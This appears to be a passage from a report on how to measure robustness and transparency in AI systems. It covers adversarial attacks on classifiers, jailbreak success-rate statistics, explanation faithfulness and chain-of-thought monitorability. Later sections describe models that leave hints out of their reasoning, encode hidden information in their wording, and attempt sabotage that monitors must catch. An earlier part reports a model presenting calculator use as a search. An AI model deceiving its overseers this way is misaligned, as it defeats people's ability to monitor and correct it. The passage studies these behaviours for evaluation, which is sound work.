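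The third step is to recheck the top scorers with a more expensive measure that nobody has optimized, such as expert review of full transcripts or records of behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues used such records to check their forecasts of how often a new model would respond badly. They had the new model write the next response in real conversations from an earlier model, and used its rate of bad responses as the forecast. Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

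Even so, one forecast underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no more accurate than assuming its rates would match the previous model's, although they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by half or more. The method also tends to miss rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

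In the benign case, selecting the top 1% of scorers is enough to lower a correlation of 0.9 to 0.54, so a lower correlation among top scorers is not in itself a sign of gaming. The evaluator should instead check whether the top scorers still do better on the costlier measure than the systems just below them. If each group has 20 systems and results on the costlier measure have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 3 points. A 2-point gap could therefore be chance, but it would be alarming if the top scorers averaged 10 points lower.

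Finally, the evaluator should write down in advance when to retire the metric, because any company that scores well on it will have reasons to keep it. The rule might be to stop using the metric for decisions if the top fifth of systems do no better than the next fifth on the costlier measure for two rounds in a row, or if scores on public items exceed those on secret items by more than 5 points. The thresholds are a matter of judgement and should be stricter where a false pass could lead to deaths. Retiring a metric breaks the record of progress over time, but if the evaluator runs the old and new metrics side by side for one round, a buyer can at least see how the same systems score on both.

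## Worked case: robustness

A requirement that a system be robust, such as the one in the EU AI Act, might refer to small changes to the system's input, conditions absent from its training, or people who try to make it misbehave. The first meaning is the narrowest and has the clearest measure, which is whether any input change smaller than a stated distance alters the output. Researchers have tested image classifiers against this definition for over a decade, and many of their scores turned out to be wrong even though the definition was fixed.

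### Robust accuracy

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that a classifier must sort into ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Testers measure the size of a change to that list in two main ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one number, and the usual limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A change with an ℓ2 distance of 1 could alter one number by the full 255 steps, or about 1,000 numbers by 8 steps each.

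A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly and would still label correctly after any allowed change. Its clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered images.

The word "any" makes robust accuracy hard to measure. If each of the 3,072 numbers can move up to 8 steps either way, one photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² versions. That number has almost 3,800 digits, so nobody can try every version. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that finding the exact answer is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast enough in general for large networks.

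Testers therefore attack the classifier, using a search algorithm to look for a change that makes it fail. Suppose a classifier labels 930 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack fools it on 180 of those. The classifier still labels the other 750 correctly, but a better attack might succeed on some of them, so the measured 75% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

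### Certificates

A certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no allowed change alters the output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get one for any classifier. The tester adds random noise to an image many times and has the classifier label each noisy copy. The "smoothed" classifier's answer is the label that comes up most often. If that label has probability *p*_A, and every other label has probability at most *p*_B, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

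*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here *R* is the certified radius and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. Testers usually set *p*_B to its largest possible value, 1 − *p*_A, which simplifies the formula to *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*_A). With noise of 0.5 and a top-label probability of 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

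The proof works by finding the worst case. Changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and some copies may cross into a region where the classifier gives another label. Among classifiers that give 99% of the copies the top label before the shift, the one that loses the most copies has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, a change of length 1 lowers the top label's probability from 99% to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%, at which point another label could win.

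Nobody can compute *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They kept the estimate deliberately low, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a given radius was too large. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, the estimate is only about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8*σ*. On ImageNet, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49%, meaning it gave the right label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of the test images. The best certified accuracy was 37% for a radius of 1 and 12% for a radius of 3.

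A certificate and an attack can together give lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. If the classifier with 37% certified accuracy still classified 50% of the images correctly under an attack limited to changes of length 1, its robust accuracy at that distance would be between 37% and 50%.

Without a stated radius, these classifiers are only partially ordered by robustness, like the models that resist different attacks. The classifier that did best at a radius of 0.5 used noise of 0.25, so its certificates can't extend beyond about 0.95, and it certifies nothing at a radius of 1. The classifier that did best at a radius of 1 used noise of 0.5 and did worse at the smaller radius. Once someone fixes the radius and the images, the score is a frequency, and any two classifiers can be ranked.

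The requirement also has to specify the kind of distance. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps stays within the usual ℓ∞ limit, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 does not cover it.

### Defences that scored well until better attacks came

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted in 2018. All nine papers claimed robustness even against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. Seven of the defences scored well because of what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Most attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards an error. A defence can make the gradient useless, by design or by accident, while leaving the classifier as easy to fool as before. The attack then fails, and the tester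 records a high robust accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and reduced robust accuracy to between 0 and 9% for six of the seven, and to 55% for the other. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered by an attack, did not rely on obfuscated gradients and kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other defences' original scores were reliable, because the same weak attack would have failed every time, but they were not valid measures of robustness.

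Inconsistent results can reveal a weak attack even before anyone has a stronger one. An attacker allowed larger changes can also make all the smaller ones, so measured robustness should never rise when the limit on changes is relaxed. With no limit, an attack should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image. Gilmer and colleagues found papers that reported higher robustness against strictly stronger attackers, a pattern they call hardness inversion. But a defence that passes such checks may still be weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had begun to treat five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues' paper as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases.

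Part of the problem was that designers chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaced that choice with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. One of the four does not use gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and robust accuracy was lower than published for all but two. For 13 classifiers, it was more than ten points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, since the accuracy it measures is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

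RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Its organizers also invite outsiders to submit attacks built for a particular defence, to keep designers from adapting their defences to those four. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that RobustBench lists 98 classifiers for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ limit, none newer than 2024. The most robust has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

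These robust classifiers are less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, and the leaderboard does not show the gap. The top classifier's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ten most robust classifiers trail the best ordinary one by an average of 21 points. Some of the gap comes from older or weaker network designs. Across all 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average gap is 12 points when Bunzel compares them with the best ordinary classifier, but 7.6 points when he compares each with an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) adds that the entries differ in training budget and in their use of synthetic images. A higher rank therefore shows that a classifier is harder to fool with these attacks, but not that its designers found a better training method.

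The metric is also flawed because it treats the original label as correct even when the altered image no longer fits it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on altered images that had fooled their best classifier. From the answers, they estimated that human robust accuracy would level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their original labels. The human study was small, but their extrapolation from many training runs levelled off at about the same point. A regulator who required 95% at this distance would be requiring classifiers to give some images labels that people consider wrong.

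### Is this the robustness that users need?

Gilmer and colleagues object that the definition seldom matches what real attackers do. In the more than fifty papers they surveyed, the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Spammers make their images from scratch, and people who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because their viewers don't mind. The usual distance measures also match human perception poorly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most images it is a large change by any of these measures.

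*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) replies that robustness to small changes is the foundation for other kinds of robustness, and that nobody can formalize similarity of meaning, the obvious alternative. The difficulty of formalizing meaning is a good reason for researchers to study distances, since a proof needs an exact set of changes, but it doesn't show that users need robustness to small changes. The argument that other kinds of robustness build on this one is partly right. An attacker who can make any change that leaves a stop sign recognizable can also make tiny changes, so a classifier that fails against tiny changes fails against this attacker too. But withstanding tiny changes is a much weaker test, because this attacker can also make larger ones. The argument also assumes that the attacker controls every pixel, which someone who can only put a sticker on the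 sign does not.

A bad score can therefore count against a system more than a good one counts for it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends judging a defence only within the limits its designers state, so the bag doesn't refute a claim about small changes, though it does show that the claim may be of limited use.

### Does it predict robustness to natural changes?

Many buyers worry more about new conditions, such as unfamiliar streets or bad weather, than about attackers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to new photographs.

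They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, one classifier falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The more accurate classifier still does better on the new photographs, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues therefore used ordinary classifiers to fit a curve, *β*, that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from standard accuracy. They then defined

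effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − *β*(standard accuracy)

If ordinary classifiers with 90% standard accuracy typically get 78% on the new photographs, a classifier with the same standard accuracy that gets 76% on them has an effective robustness of −2 points.

Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, predicted effective robustness weakly at best. Small differences between neighbouring video frames were a partial exception. Adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training also lowered their overall accuracy. On the hardest frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers were on average 8.5 points less accurate than other ResNet-50s in the first set and 0.7 points less accurate in the second.

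Later work supports this conclusion. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) reports that ordinary accuracy fully explains the correlation between errors under attack and errors on naturally different data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarially trained classifiers did even worse on ObjectNet than their lower clean accuracy predicted. ObjectNet shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, and these classifiers apparently did worse because they relied more on cues like the background.

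Random noise is different, because increasing the distance to the nearest error provably increases robustness to it, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains. The paper adds that robustness to attack can also serve as a proxy for robustness to some common corruptions. A robust accuracy of 75% is therefore some evidence of how well a classifier will work with a grainy camera, but very little evidence of its performance in a new city.

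### Attack success rates for language models

No simple distance between prompts would work for language models, because inserting "not" into a request is a small edit that should change the answer, while a complete paraphrase should not change it. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the problems researchers now study in language models are less clearly defined than the old ones, and harder to solve and evaluate. Evaluators mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as having made the system misbehave.

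Chouldechova and colleagues treat this rate as an estimate of a probability that the evaluator must define beforehand. The definition covers which responses count as misbehaviour, how likely an attacker is to pursue each goal, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows. It must also cover how results combine into a rate, because the usual name is misleading. Most published rates are the share of *goals* that an attacker achieves, and the attacker may get many attempts at each.

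If each attack attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. A developer could truthfully report either figure for the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method's score used the most promising of 392 responses per goal, while the older one's used a single response. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%.

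They also took 160 unmodified requests from another study and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the other study's 17 attack methods had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of a method's apparent strength may have come from the number of attempts.

The calculation for repeated attempts works for a single goal but can mislead when applied to an average across goals. Suppose the average success rate is 2%. If 2% of attempts succeed for every goal, the attacker will achieve 87% of goals at least once in 100 attempts at each. If attempts always succeed for 2% of goals and never for the others, the share of goals achieved stays at 2% however many attempts the attacker makes. The average is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to repeat the attempts and record the results for each goal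 separately.

The list of requests can also inflate the attack success rate. Ten of the 160 requests were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might do so in seven, and would not in two. Answering those last two breaks no rules but still raises a system's attack success rate.

A test in which every attempt fails is easy to overstate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. That holds only for attempts of the same kind, and a 1% rate would still give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. As with image classifiers, even a strong attack with full knowledge of the model gives only an upper bound on worst-case robustness (*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, 2025).

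### Correcting for the judge's errors

An automated judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it correctly leaves alone, and its false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. If *α* is the true success rate of a single attempt, then on average

reported rate = sensitivity × *α* + false positive rate × (1 − *α*)

Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. For a system with a true rate of 5%, the judge correctly flags 4.5% of all responses and wrongly flags another 9.5%, so the measured rate is 14%. For a system with a true rate of 10%, correct and false flags each make up 9%, so the measured rate is 18%. The second system misbehaves twice as often as the first, but its measured rate is only about 29% higher.

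Rearranging the equation gives the general form of the correction used earlier to compare two systems that a judge had flagged equally often:

*α* = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The correction turns 14% back into (14 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 5%, and 18% back into 10%. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems, a buyer who only wants to rank them can skip the correction, because the system with the higher true rate will also have the higher reported rate. A regulator with a limit of 10% needs the correction, because both reported rates exceed the limit and neither corrected rate does.

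The correction works only if the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. The evaluator must also measure the judge's error rates on the system under test, by having people apply the written definition of misbehaviour to a sample of its responses. Knowing the judge's overall accuracy is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This would happen if the judge flagged 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from one system, and 90% and 30% from the other. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones but rarely made this error with other models. Error rates can also differ between attack methods, so the evaluator has to check each method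 separately.

When misbehaviour is rare, the result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the evaluator assumes a false positive rate of 10% when it is actually 8%, a system that misbehaves in 5% of attempts gets an estimate of 2.6%. Sampling error also adds uncertainty. With 500 attempts, and a false positive rate estimated from 200 harmless responses, the 95% confidence interval for that system runs from 0 to about 11%. The evaluator could narrow the interval by having people check more harmless responses.

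The formula also covers only single attempts. Suppose a system never misbehaves, and a judge with a 10% false positive rate reviews ten responses for each goal. If the judge's errors are independent, it will report at least one success for about 65% of the goals. An evaluator who counts the best of many attempts therefore needs a judge with a far lower false positive rate, or people to confirm each success.

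### Which robustness claims can be measured

The table gives claims that these methods can support, using figures from the examples above, and one that they cannot.

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 37% of these images keep the right label under any change of ℓ2 length below 1" | Certificate | Larger changes and other distances |
| "At most 75% of these images keep the right label under any change of up to 8 steps" | Attack | How far a better attack would lower the figure |
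| "Accuracy on these new photographs is 2 points below what standard accuracy predicts" | Test on natural images | Attackers, and conditions missing from the photographs |
| "One attempt from this set of attacks succeeds 5% of the time" | Attack success rate, corrected for the judge | Other attacks and repeated attempts |
| "Nobody can make this system misbehave" | None | |

Testers can refute the last claim with one example, but no finite number of failed attacks can establish it. A certificate comes closest because it covers every change in a set. But someone must first define that set mathematically, and nobody has done so for everything a person might type to a chatbot. Developers can still make the narrower claims honestly if they state the limits. When they measure robust accuracy by attack, that means writing "at most 75%" rather than "75%", which reads like a guarantee.

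## Worked case: transparency

"Transparent" has no shared definition, unlike "robust" among researchers who test image classifiers, and someone who writes it into a requirement may mean any of three things. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans. A regulator who wants to know what data the developer trained the system on needs the developer to disclose it. A rejected applicant who wants to know why needs an explanation of one output. A bank employee who supervises the system and wants to follow its reasoning closely enough to stop it before it does harm needs that reasoning to be visible.

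A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose current edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Only one of its 100 points depends on whether users can see the text a model writes while reasoning, so a developer could hide all that text and still score 99.

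Proposals also differ on who should see a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to show raw reasoning to qualified outsiders such as embedded evaluators. They do not ask for public release, because competitors could train their own models on the text and it sometimes contains dangerous information. A developer who followed this advice would make oversight easier but would not earn the index's point, which requires access for ordinary users.

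### Disclosure by a developer

The index covers companies that build foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. The 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. One indicator is whether the developer discloses how much computing power the final training run used.

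Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its initial scores and could correct or add to its disclosures, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

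| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the reports | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the team for six others | 41 | 95 |

These averages rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, but the changes don't reliably measure how much transparency itself changed. The 2024 team used the same indicators as in 2023 but a different procedure, which let companies publish new information in their reports. Companies did so on 16.6 indicators on average. The public did learn more, partly because the team had asked companies for the information.

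The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because only nine indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones. It also matters who prepared the reports. Companies that prepared their own averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Part of that gap may reflect real secrecy, but the team probably also missed some information that a company would have supplied. On six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as whether the model's weights are available, the gap was proportionally much smaller, with averages of 4.6 and 3.5 points.

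Wan and colleagues partly correct for the change of companies by looking at the nine they scored in both years, seven of which scored lower in 2025. Some losses are clear without comparing total scores. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. These cases support the claim that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts, but not that transparency fell by 17 points, because a point did not measure the same thing in both years.

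### A measure or a weighted checklist?

The total is a formative composite, like the Apgar score, and each topic's weight is the number of indicators it has. Data acquisition accounts for 12 points, model risks for 5, and internal accountability for 3.

These weights matter more for some comparisons than for others. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, with ten points that only Google earned and eight that only Amazon earned. If a buyer gives double weight to any three of Amazon's eight, Amazon comes out ahead. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not, while OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic did not, for the terms of its bug bounty and its policy on deleting user data. Most buyers would therefore rank Anthropic higher on disclosure whatever weights they chose, and they could do so without a total score.

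The usefulness of the disclosures is also open to question. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) objected in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, also published by the research group EleutherAI, that the first edition really measured how well companies document commercial products. Lambert prefers to define transparency as "openness in good faith". Wan and colleagues treat openness, meaning public access to at least a model's weights, as separate from public access to information. In their results, Writer scored 72 without releasing its flagship model's weights, while Meta released its weights and scored 31. A researcher who wants to experiment on a model would get more from Meta, and a hospital choosing a supplier might get more from Writer. The critics are right that the index suits the hospital better, but this is an objection to the index's name more than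 to what it measures.

Wan and colleagues, of the index team, acknowledge that earlier editions awarded points for disclosures that were not useful, such as saying that a language model can do "text generation". A company now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimized for after the initial training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, says that the team raised its standards so that disclosures "provide useful information".

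Another change seems to work against this aim. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, and it can now earn the point by saying so and naming the company that does know. This is fair to the developer, but a disclosure can then earn full marks for energy without telling the public how much was used. The point shows that the developer answered the question, which is a different construct from whether the reader got the information.

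Publishing example answers may also have changed what companies write. Wan and colleagues report that almost every IBM disclosure copies the format of their examples. This need not be a harmful Goodhart effect, because a company that answers a good question to raise its score has still answered it. The team openly regards the index as a way to shape companies as well as to study them. To find out whether the answers help anyone, an evaluator would have to give them to their intended readers and see what those readers can do with them. Some indicators come close to measuring this. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two published the code and prompts needed to repeat them, and none disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A reader who wants to check a company's claims learns more from these three facts than from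 the company's total score.

### Explanations of a single output

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved on a particular input, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) applies this definition of faithfulness, taken partly from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, to American credit law. A lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and under the official interpretation these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Suppose a model marks an applicant down for living in a certain district, but the letter gives a short credit history as the reason. The applicant may find this explanation plausible even though it is unfaithful and may conceal discrimination. A survey of whether applicants found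 their letters helpful would therefore not measure faithfulness.

Testers often check faithfulness by deleting whatever the explanation names as important:

1. Record the probability that the model gives to its answer.
2. Delete the words or features that the explanation names.
3. Run the model again and record the new probability of the same answer.
4. Subtract the new probability from the old one. A large drop counts as evidence that the explanation is faithful.

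Jay DeYoung and colleagues called the result comprehensiveness in 2020. They also defined a companion score, sufficiency, for which the tester keeps *only* the named words and a small drop is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

A made-up spam filter starts every message at a 10% probability of being spam. It adds 70 percentage points if the message contains "prize" or "winner" (or both) and 10 points if it contains "link", so a message with all three words gets 90%. One explanation of this result names "prize" and another names "link".

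| Explanation | Probability after deleting the word | Drop | Probability with only that word | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 90% | 0 | 80% | 10 |
| "link" | 80% | 10 | 20% | 70 |

"Link" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because deleting "prize" while "winner" is still there changes nothing, and the filter still flags the message. "Prize" is much better by sufficiency, because it is almost enough by itself to get a message flagged. Both results are correct, and someone who only highlights "prize" has not said which of these two facts they mean.

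Some explanations give each word a number, and testers can score these by how well the numbers predict changes in the model's output. One such score is

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

where lower is better. Suppose an explanation credits "prize" and "winner" with 35 points each. If the tester deletes only "prize", the explanation predicts a drop of 35 points, but the real drop is zero. If the tester deletes both words, the predicted and actual drops are both 70. The same explanation looks poor or perfect depending on which deletions the tester tries.

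Deleting features also produces inputs unlike any in the training data, and the model may react to the damage itself. Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that a photograph shows a dog. A tester puts a grey square over the dog's head, the feature cited in the explanation, and the probability falls to 50%. If a square of the same size and colour over the grass instead lowers the probability from 95% to 65%, then 30 of the 45 points may have little to do with the head. Subtracting the 30 points helps only if both squares disturb the classifier equally, which is hard to know. Testers can instead retrain the model on inputs that already lack the features, so that such inputs are familiar. But then they are testing a different model from the one the applicant wanted explained.

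### How far faithfulness scores disagree

Faithfulness tests often disagree in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applied two such tests to written explanations from four language models. On one set of questions, the tests gave opposite verdicts in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% across the models.

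Even when tests agree, they may not be measuring faithfulness. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that tests that work similarly, such as those that change an image a few pixels at a time, tend to rank explanations alike. It warns that picking only one kind of test may lead to a biased selection. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, such tests share a method, so their agreement is weak evidence that they measure faithfulness.

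One way to find the best test is to try each on pairs of explanations where the more faithful one is already known. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful explanation in such a pair higher. But it is hard to know which explanation is more faithful. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the study compared faithful explanations with random ones. A test that can't tell these apart is useless, but one that can may still fail to separate two reasonable explanations, which is the comparison a bank would need.

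Shanklin and colleagues doubt that there is a single best test. They rewrote eight tests in a common form and found that each specifies details that the word "faithful" leaves open: what the explanation should convey about the model, which altered inputs are relevant, and how to combine the results. In Adcock and Collier's scheme, the tests share a background concept but use different systematized concepts, so more data would not reconcile them. This seems right for the spam filter, though it probably doesn't account for all of the 48%. Some of that could be plain error, and Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that a few choices, such as what to put in place of a deleted feature, could count as either error or a difference in concept.

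### Can people predict or correct the system?

The use of the explanation has to determine the details, and the bank's letter shows how much they matter. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's score with that of an approved reference applicant and dividing the difference among the factors. If two factors count against the applicant only in combination, the method assigns half of their joint effect to each.

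Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a higher score means a riskier applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter, but the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

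The letter fails here although it reports the largest shares of blame accurately. One of its legal purposes is to help people correct errors. An evaluator could test that directly by planting one error in each of several hundred invented credit files, handing out the files with or without a letter, and counting how many people find the error. To test prediction, the evaluator could show people an explanation of one decision, ask what the system would decide in a slightly different case, and compare their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanation. If 75% of the first group and 60% of the second are right, the explanation raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for those readers on those cases.

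Such tests can use ordinary cases without grey squares, and a convincing but false explanation should lead people to wrong predictions. But the results depend on the readers. A loan officer may be able to use an explanation that baffles an applicant, so a failed test could mean that the explanation was false or only that it was hard to follow. For written explanations, Davies and Bearman cite an evaluation of 18 leading models by Harry Mayne and colleagues, who report that the models' own explanations help predict what the models do.

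### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before answering. To test whether this text is a complete record of how the model reached its answer, researchers ask a question once normally and once with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. They keep the cases where the hint changed the answer to C and count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that models do not always mention the hint in these cases.

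Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 60 of those 200, a mention rate of 30%. Some of the switches may be due to chance, since models often answer differently when asked twice. Suppose repeated runs without the hint suggest that 20 of the 200 switches would have happened anyway, and the model mentioned the hint in none of those 20. The mention rate among answers that the hint changed is then 60 out of 180, or 33%.

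A low rate shows that the written reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer. It doesn't show that the model meant to hide it, or that the reasoning would also leave out a plan to steal data. A model can follow a hint with little reasoning, but it may be unable to carry out a long plan without writing parts of it down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore limits its measure to harmful actions that require reasoning.

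A high mention rate is limited evidence too, because the researchers can check only the influences they planted. Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and hints test for only the first, in which the model settles on an answer and then composes a justification. In the second, the text only gives the model room to compute and doesn't reflect what it computes. Testers check for this by altering or removing part of the text and seeing whether performance suffers as expected. In the third, the model encodes information in its choice of words. Testers check for this by paraphrasing the text. If the model then does worse although the apparent meaning is the same, the original wording carried information that readers could not see.

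The bank employee needs to catch harmful actions, and even perfect faithfulness would not be enough for that. Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for catching them and propose an indicator for each.

| Condition | Proposed indicator |
|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Outside access to the raw text and to details of the model's design |
| People can read it | Average legibility, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
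| It reflects the real computation | Scores on a set of tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviours that the monitor misses |
| The reasoning adds something to watching the model's actions | Difference in the monitor's performance with and without the reasoning |

Legibility is the easiest of these to score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* treats what a human can follow as a lower bound on what monitors in general can use, since an AI monitor might well read text that a person can't. The paper separates legibility from faithfulness, so a clear account of reasoning that never took place would still score 4 for legibility.

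The last indicator, which Davies and Bearman call uplift, is closest to the employee's purpose. Suppose a monitor that sees only a model's actions catches 60 of 100 sabotage attempts, and one that also reads the reasoning catches 85. The uplift is 25 points, provided both monitors raise false alarms equally often, since a monitor that flags everything would catch all 100. Uplift can shrink even if the reasoning stays as informative as before. If better software let the first monitor catch 84 while the second still caught 85, the uplift would be one point. An evaluator should report both detection rates as well as the uplift.

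Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three reported uplift in full, but each covered the other four indicators only partly. The companies also used different tasks and definitions, so nobody can use the published figures to rank their models.

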